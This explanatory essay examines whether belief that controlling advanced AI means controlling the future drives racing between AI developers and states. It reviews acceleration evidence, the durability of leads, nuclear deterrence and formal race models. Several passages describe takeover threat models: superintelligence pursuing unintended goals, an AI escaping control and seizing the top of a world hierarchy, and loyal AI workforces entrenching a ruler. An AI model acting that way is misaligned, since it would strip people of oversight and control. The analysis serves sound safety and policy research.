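# How belief in controlling advanced AI affects racing and cooperation between developers and states

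## The belief that controlling advanced AI means controlling the future

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and some people in government, believe that whoever controls the most advanced AI will control the long-run future. If this "control belief" is right, coming second could mean living under the winner's rules permanently, so a company or state that holds it has a strong reason to hurry, or to join with some rivals against others. A developer in a hurry may then spend less on making its systems safe. Both effects are plausible, but neither is inevitable. Companies also race for money, and a developer can move fast without being careless.

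Definitions vary between writers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that it may be as far above us as we are above frogs or field mice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that forecast dates have since moved much closer. A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that builds models at or near the highest current capability.

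A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sets the standard at "complete world domination". Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as one party's rule, becomes very hard to reverse. The belief that controlling advanced AI means controlling the future depends on both. A country that dominated the world for five years and then lost that position would have done a great deal of harm or good, but it would not have controlled the long-run future.

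### From a small lead to permanent control

Bostrom's book and *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, are the best-known statements of the argument. Bostrom wrote about competing projects in general, while Aschenbrenner wrote about the United States and China and argued that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

The argument begins with the claim that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can run a very large number of copies, and each generation of systems helps to build a better one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and its runaway form is called an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner expected automated research to produce a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

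A small lead can then widen. Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The leader finishes its fourth round after 22.5 months, when a rival on the same path but six months behind has finished only one. If each round instead takes twice as long as the last, because the easy discoveries come first, the same six-month lead never amounts to more than one round. Bostrom compared the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence with the gap between the leading projects. If the transition takes weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the leader gets there alone, whereas several projects get there together if it takes decades.

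The leader next turns its technical lead into power over others. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways this could happen. One is a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems. The other is economic, with faster science and more productive industry shifting the distribution of power until rivals no longer matter. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

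The last step in the argument is that this control would be permanent. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. A ruler with an AI workforce would depend on them much less. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a leader could build AI workers "singularly loyal" to one person, backed by armies of robots and drones. Nothing obvious would bring down such a regime if it had no foreign rivals left and no domestic checks.

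Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that these claims combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Speed matters most for the control belief, because if AI improves AI over thirty years, competitors would have time to copy each other.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence on the first step is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems and had extensive access to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts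 for most of the gain. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived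 and is not inevitable.

AI agents have done less well in tests of unaided research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to discover a new training technique that matched the gains from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that, in their own first trials, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that frontier agents produced. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks with easily verified answers, where it has improved quickly.

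The two sets of findings are compatible, because AI can double the output of a laboratory full of people without being able to run a project alone. But the argument for a decisive advantage assumes that the speed-up compounds, which would have a much larger effect than a single doubling. There is now good evidence of some acceleration at one leading developer, but the case for compounding rests only on extrapolation.

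### How long leads last

If small leads were already widening, the gap between the best models and those behind them should be growing. The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index to when the open model's weights became public.

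| Open-weight model | Days behind the closed frontier at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier. Epoch AI puts the average lag on its own index since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where an attacker's edge might matter most. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

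The leading companies are even closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

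So nobody holds a public lead of the size that Aschenbrenner had in mind. The figures cover only released models, though, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also measure the lead in time, while the difference in capability is what would matter in a conflict. If the whole frontier speeds up, that difference grows even when the lag in months stays constant. At METR's central estimate, four months of progress today equals about eight months at the earlier pace, with a range of five months to a year. Computing power is also far less evenly spread than model quality. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the country that can run more of them might pull away even from a close rival.

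Rivals can catch up without matching the leader's research, either by stealing its models or by training their own on its outputs (distillation). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress theft. They place AI companies at levels two to three on a five-level security scale, where level five means protection against the best-resourced state attackers, and doubt that a few months of work could get any of them to level five. A state that steals a model's weights gets the result of the research without paying for it. Theft helps rivals less during an intelligence explosion, because a stolen model soon goes out of date and the thief needs skilled staff and a great many chips to improve it. With current leads of three to six months, however, theft looks like a serious obstacle to dominance.

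The size of the lead needed for control also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. The control belief is most alarming if reaching some particular level gives mastery over everyone just one level below. They think it more likely that mastery, if it comes at all, requires being far ahead, for example at level 30 when the others are at level 15. Diminishing returns to data and computing power would make such a gap hard to open, but a run of discoveries in algorithms, each making the next one easier, could still open it.

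### Whether a lead would bring dominance

Fearon objects that even spectacular AI-driven growth would not give a state control over a nuclear-armed rival. A state with a secure second strike, meaning it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. The United States' wealth and nuclear weapons have given it no noticeable power to coerce North Korea.

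Fearon argues that AGI could produce a wonder weapon that cancels nuclear deterrence only by making possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so no leader could know the odds of success. The targeted state could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by a private coin toss, which no amount of intelligence could predict. If missile defences improved enormously, it could put bombs on undersea vehicles or smuggle small ones into the attacker's cities. Fearon allows one exception, something close to mass mind control, but regards it as fanciful.

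Fearon's argument is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that reaching AGI first obviously leads to dominance. It is weaker if change is very fast, because air-gapping a command system or building a new class of submarine takes time. Fearon notes that time lags could matter, at least in conventional war. His argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons, which most countries don't have.

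Rendall and colleagues make a different objection to Fearon, who doubts the value of defining superintelligence when nobody can yet conceive of it and prefers to ask what it could not do. They argue that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable, since viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. In their view, people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The objection is a good one, but it does little to support racing, because if nobody can say what superintelligence could do, nobody can be confident that it would give its owner control of the world. Fearon adds that if its powers had no limit, racing for them would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for citizens to trust even their own government with them. A commentary from LawAI, a group that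 works on law and AI, makes a similar argument. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not "rule the world", and if AGI undermines deterrence, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins.

Slow adoption is a separate obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Military power is also slow to build, since even a good design for a drone swarm needs factories, supply chains, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever state best reorganised its defence industry, which depends more on its government and society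 than on its AI. Proponents of the control belief respond that superintelligence would remove these bottlenecks, for instance by running the factories itself. That is possible, but it adds another assumption to an argument that already relies on several. Delays between invention and use also give rivals time to copy or steal the invention.

### Whether anyone would be in control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, rejects the assumption that someone would control advanced AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out its view that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals its makers did not intend. On this view, if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, so no human would win a race to build it.

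That forecast is much more confident than most. Rendall and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones, and they quote a 2023 review in which Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either way. They still consider loss of control the most important difference between an AI race and earlier arms races. A state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control could take that place instead.

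Controlling the first AGI would not be enough to secure control of the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the system's successors might go wrong later, that a faction could seize a well-behaved system and misuse it, and that competitive pressure might lead people to hand over power to AI gradually. A winner who had to worry about these risks could not use its advantage freely. The risks matter most for lock-in, the step with the least evidence. No government has ever ruled with an AI workforce, so there is no record of how long such rule lasts.

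People who believe that superintelligence will decide the future often also believe that some company or state will be able to direct it. These doubts apply only to the second belief. Someone who holds the first but rejects the second has no reason to race and good reason to want everyone to stop.

### Two causal claims and the other reasons to race

The belief that controlling advanced AI means controlling the future can change what people do whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, argues that how close AGI is and what its consequences would really be matter less for deterrence and stability than what decision-makers believe about them.

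The first causal claim is that the control belief makes developers and states race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the reasoning with a table of payoffs for two parties. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, and the control belief makes holding back alone the worst outcome because it lets a rival dominate permanently. If the party that held back could instead catch up later, and its payoff were 2.5, holding back would be the better response to a rival that raced.

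Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would be so dangerous that they value mutual racing at only 1. That is still higher than the 0 for holding back while the rival races, so their case against racing depends heavily on the chance of changing what the rival does. The belief could also lead to actions other than racing. Weaker parties might pool their efforts or bargain for a share of control, and a state that expected to lose might turn to sabotage or preventive war.

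The second claim is that racing reduces safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time a developer spends on making a system safe, including any delay it accepts for that purpose. In a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety because the others do or might. Even when budgets hold steady, racing can leave less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason, each generation of models is available for half as long before the next replaces it, so researchers have half as much time to learn from it. But developers also have a reason to invest in safety, because customers may punish one whose product fails. Some safety research also needs the most capable models, as subjects or assistants, which is one of the main arguments for racing.

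The definition of racing can settle either claim by accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by its motive, the goal of reaching AGI before others, and elsewhere describe it as investing more while giving less priority to safety. This suits their purpose of criticising a policy, but it doesn't work for testing causes, because a race that includes neglect of safety reduces safety by definition. A causal test needs a definition that an observer can apply without knowing the motive or the safety budget, such as speeding up development in response to a rival's actual or feared progress.

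Several ordinary motives, most obviously profit, would also lead developers to race. Customers move to the better model, so a company has reason to hurry even if it thinks AI is a product like any other. Such a company would mind coming second, but it would settle for a smaller market share and stop paying for extra capability when customers did. A company that believed controlling advanced AI meant controlling the future would keep spending well past the point of commercial return, and would sometimes keep its strongest model for its own research instead of selling it. It would also care who its rival was and how much worse that rival's safe victory would be than its own. This difference is called enmity in race models.

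People who race for prestige want credit for being first, so they will pursue public milestones, announce them quickly, and lose interest in a milestone once someone else has reached it. Someone who fears domination, by contrast, has strong reason to keep going after a rival succeeds, and may prefer to keep their own successes quiet.

Ordinary security fears are harder to distinguish from the control belief, because both concern power. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. A government can spend heavily on military AI because it fears drones and cyberattacks, without thinking that AI will decide the world's future. Such a government should be content with parity, spread its money over many weapons, and accept limits that it can verify. A government that holds the control belief would see parity as temporary, lasting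 only until someone pulls ahead, and would concentrate on systems that could automate research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction when they exclude ordinary technological competition from their definition, because such competition has no end point and the loser can catch up.

Public statements are weak evidence for any of these motives, because talk of winning or losing the future is also useful to companies seeking investment and politicians seeking votes. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, charges that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. OpenAI has cited the race with China to argue against restrictions on copyrighted training material, which could reflect a sincere fear or a wish for cheap data. Conduct can be ambiguous too. Anthropic's redactions from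 METR's report would make sense whether the company was guarding its profits or feared a rival's dominance.

Private records are stronger evidence of motive than public statements, especially if they date from before there was much money to be made. Choices that force a trade-off between motives are stronger still, such as a company giving up revenue to stay ahead or a government turning down verified parity. Experiments can isolate the effect of belief by varying only what participants believe about the prize. To test the second claim, researchers can compare one developer's safety effort before and after a rival's advance. They should measure that effort both in total and as a share of the developer's staff and computing power, because a growing company can devote more to safety each year while the share falls. A low share alone does not show that competition reduced safety effort, since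 a developer without rivals might have devoted just as little.

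## Models in which developers choose between speed and safety once

The claims that the control belief makes developers race and that racing reduces safety are partly about incentives. A formal model can show whether the incentives are what people suppose, but it can't show what developers do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which several later models extend.

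### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, for example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that ruins every team.

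Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that preferred a disaster to a rival's victory.

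Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, because a team can trade one for the other. If full precautions delay a team by ten months, a capability gap of 0.3 is a three-month lead.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Write Δ for the gap between them, s for the leader's safety and e for enmity. The laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. If it does this by the smallest possible margin, it wins, and its expected payoff is almost exactly s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard's payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

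s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e without provoking the laggard. Taking more would lose it the race, and taking fewer would add risk without any benefit. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses min(1, Δ/e), the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The laggard gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would accept almost any risk for a chance of winning. The leader therefore has to cut precautions until the laggard could not overtake it even by taking none. If the teams mind each other's success half as much (enmity of 0.5) and nothing else changes, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. To pass the leader, the laggard would have to drop its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Staying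 behind is worth half of 0.6, also 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to try.

### How the control belief changes the calculation

The model sets the value of a team's own success at 1 and of disaster at 0, so enmity is the difference in value between winning and seeing a rival win safely, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. The size of the prize matters through this ratio.

A company might value a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 100 and a rival's at 60, since it could still run a decent business in second place. Its enmity is then 0.4. If it comes to believe that the winner will control the long-run future, it might value its own victory at 1,000 and the rival's still at 60, which raises its enmity to 0.94. If two such companies are racing and the gap is 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 68%. Enmity rises further if the company expects to suffer under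 the rival's rule.

A larger prize does not always have this effect. Someone who expects powerful AI to cure diseases and enrich everyone might value their own victory at 1,000 and a rival's at 900, which gives an enmity of only 0.1. Enmity rises when people believe that most of the value will go to whoever controls the AI.

The belief also matters only when the race is close. A leader with a gap of 1 or more, which is enough to cover the delay from full precautions, takes them all even when enmity is at its maximum. Publicly measured leads are now a few months, but nobody knows how much delay full precautions would add. If they added three months, a leader three months ahead could take them all and still win. If they added two years, the same lead would be a gap of 0.125, and the chance of disaster at maximum enmity would be 87.5%.

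The model supports the second causal claim better than the first. It shows that the control belief can make an existing race more dangerous. It cannot show that the belief would make anyone enter a race or spend more on one, because every team in the model is already racing and can go faster only by cutting safety.

### More teams and better information

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Extra teams are dangerous because they make a close runner-up more likely. The average gap is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so going from two teams to five halves it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But a merger between the second and third teams could produce a stronger runner-up and leave the leader less room for precautions.

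Their most surprising result is that knowledge can be dangerous. They compare three situations, in which no team knows any capability (including its own), each team knows only its own, and every team knows them all. Putting a maximum capability of 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
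|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' weighs a small gain in its chance of winning against the extra risk, and it has no particular reason to think the race is close. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams sacrifice safety for speed. If teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the leader does so whenever the runner-up is close behind.

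Letting teams know every team's capability, rather than only their own, can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know them all. Adding teams can also either raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and the maximum is 6, going from two teams to five at enmity 0.5 lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks with safety.

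*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revises the result on information by making the race partly a matter of luck. In the original model, a team that is slightly ahead wins for certain, so either of two evenly matched teams can gain the whole prize by cutting safety very slightly. In the new model, the chance of winning rises smoothly with a team's lead in score, at a rate set by a "decisiveness" parameter. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its only rival's wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and more than 99% of the time if it is 50.

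They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close take more risks with safety. The second effect is stronger when the race is very decisive, as in the original model. When luck matters more, the first effect can be stronger, and public information is then safer than private information because teams that know only their own capability never learn that they are too far behind to win, so they keep taking risks.

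*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft by the same three researchers, simulates a race between two teams with enmity of 0.9. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as either. But developers know a good deal about their own systems, so the useful comparison is between private and public information, and which of these is safer depends on how much luck affects who wins.

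The control belief can therefore also raise the danger without making people more hostile to their rivals. Those who expect a small lead to widen through AI self-improvement will think the race very decisive and give up more safety to gain or keep that lead.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as given. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI and reduces the firm's chance of reaching it first.

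The paper's first main result is that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. A firm's spending on safety helps only if that firm wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals, whereas its spending on speed can help it beat all of them.

The second result is a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Below that size, the expected value is positive. Firms race in the negative case because one that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

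A toy calculation, much simpler than their model, shows how both results can arise. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is proportional to the share of its resources it puts into speed, and that this share is also the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and everyone else 0, and a catastrophe gives every firm a payoff of -1.

| Equal firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected value of AGI to each firm |
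|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |

With four firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that left while the other three continued would face a 25% chance of catastrophe and have no chance of the prize, an expected value of −0.25, so each firm stays. The critical market size in this example is three.

These firms do not hold the control belief, because they lose only the prize if a rival wins safely. Ordinary profit can therefore sustain a race that every firm would rather not be in. If each firm instead thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe, two firms are enough to produce such a race. Each puts a third of its resources into speed, and the expected value of AGI to each is −0.33. In this example, the control belief makes the race more dangerous and worse for the firms, but a race can start without it.

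Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. In a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can put more into both speed and safety. Limiting every developer's computing power could then make AI less safe. The model also suggests why executives might warn about AI and call for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up, so supporting one is compatible with self-interest.

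Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives every laboratory its own computing power instead of a share of a fixed pool, so an extra laboratory adds resources to the industry. Each laboratory chooses once how much of it to put into research that makes AI more capable. Gan borrows a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and sets the model up so that three competing laboratories choose that speed. The risk is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. These figures illustrate how risk rises with the number of laboratories and are not estimates of the real danger.

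That calculation assumes that the industry's total risk at any given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, each may slow down as their number grows, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what they collectively stand to gain. Total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates. The finding that more competitors mean more danger therefore still holds when the assumption about resources changes, but the claim that each competitor becomes more reckless may not.

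Gan's model also treats the size of the prize and the decisiveness of the contest as separate quantities. For three laboratories, making the contest half as decisive cuts the risk from 75% to 49%, and making it twice as decisive raises it to 81%. Decisiveness and the prize's share of the total stakes affect the laboratories' speed only through their product, so halving or doubling that share has the same effect. The prize in the model is commercial leadership, but a laboratory that expected the winner to control the future would see the prize as much larger.

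The two models differ on what happens if one developer holds back. In the University of Chicago's account, a convincing commitment by one developer should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every survivor keeps, and restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

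### Sharing the winnings

If enmity comes from the difference between winning and losing, developers could reduce it by agreeing in advance to share the prize. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

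Two numbers describe the clause. One is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, τ. The other, d, measures how far the donations miss what a firm cares about. At d = 0 a firm values donated money as much as its own winnings, and at d = 1 the donations are worth no more to it than a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

In the earlier race with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 70%. If the winner must donate half the prize to causes with d = 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56, the leader's safety rises to 0.54 and the chance of disaster drops to 46%. With a pledge of about 75%, enmity falls to 0.3 and the leader can take full precautions.

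Both firms gain from the larger pledge. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.85, because a safe AI with most of the profits given away is worth more to it than a 30% chance of keeping everything. The laggard's rises from 0 to about 0.6, since it values what the donations achieve. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. In their design the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up its winnings while a rival keeps its own.

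If d = 1, the multiplier is 1 and the clause has no effect, however much the winner gives away. All the competitors have to value the recipients, which might be harder to arrange between the United States and China than between two companies in California.

The control belief also weakens windfall clauses. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize, which may include market share or economic power as well as profits. But a company or state that fears permanent rule by its rival will not be much reassured by a promise of donations. The winner would have to share control over the AI itself, for example through joint ownership or a veto, and keep its promise after gaining the power to break it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and renege. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition make this possible, so people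 who expect the winner to gain one have the strongest motive to race and also the most reason to distrust a windfall clause.

### What the results depend on

The models assume that the race has one winner, which is a large part of the control belief. They can therefore show how people who hold the belief might act, but they provide no evidence that it is true. If several developers reach powerful AI within months of each other and share the market, second place is worth more and enmity is lower than in a race with one winner.

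That would not necessarily make the outcome safer. With several powerful systems in use, a careless loser could also cause a disaster. The 2022 draft therefore makes the overall risk depend on a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. The risk rises as the loser's weight grows, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and partly because each team relies on the other's precautions. When enmity is 1 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, giving the loser half the weight halves the safety each team chooses, unless they were already taking full precautions.

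Armstrong and colleagues also assume a fixed trade-off between speed and safety, in which each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the laggard would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader could take twice the precautions. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%, the same improvement as halving enmity. The model gives no reason to expect a race to the bottom on precautions that customers demand anyway, which may not slow developers at all. Research that lets developers add safety with less loss of speed can therefore reduce the danger without changing anyone's beliefs about the prize, although developers may offset part of the benefit. In Gan's model, competing laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels roughly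 a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also know exactly how dangerous their own systems are, whereas real developers disagree about this. A trailing developer that underestimates the danger will be more tempted to overtake, so a cautious leader may have to cut precautions to stay ahead.

The assumption that everyone chooses only once may be the one that most favours a bad outcome. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the same result gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. But such teams can also respond to each other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, classify both *Racing to the Precipice* and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' paper as static games with once-and-for-all decisions. In such a game, no developer can slow down on condition that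 its rival does the same, or speed up again if the rival breaks its word.

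## Models in which developers can watch each other and slow down

Real developers can see some of what their rivals do and change course in response. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. The question became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

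### Racing and pacing against a moving threshold

Each firm in the model chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold marks how much capability current safety research and institutions can handle. The firms can't influence this threshold, which rises at a constant speed, g, slower than full-speed development. The firms face no danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk may grow as that firm moves further ahead of the threshold. If the firms pause, existing AI models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

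A firm's full-speed progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β.

A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are both at the threshold advance together at the threshold's speed. If one firm is behind, it races, and the leader may pause to let it catch up. Two level firms that are already far above the threshold keep racing even under this strategy, because during a long wait they would forgo growth and remain exposed to the disaster. Pacing therefore has to start before capabilities get too far ahead of safety.

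### A case with a constant hazard

Suppose the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, is the same everywhere above the threshold. Time is measured in years, the discount rate is 0.10, joint profits grow at a rate of 0.05 when both firms race, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. Both firms start at the threshold, each earning 1 a year.

If both pace, their profits grow at 0.025 without any risk, which is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3. If both race, the value to each is

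1/(0.10 − 0.05 + hazard).

The two are equal at a hazard of 0.025, roughly a 2.5% chance of disaster each year. At a hazard of 0.04, joint racing is worth only 11.1, so both firms would rather pace together.

This preference alone does not give either firm a reason to pace. What a firm could gain by racing alone depends on α and β separately, and joint growth of 0.05 is compatible with many values of each. Take α = 0.15 and β = 0.10. If each firm had to pick one speed and keep it forever, the value to a firm at a hazard of 0.04 would be:

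| The firm's own choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 13.3 | 6.1 |
| Race | 25.0 | 11.1 |

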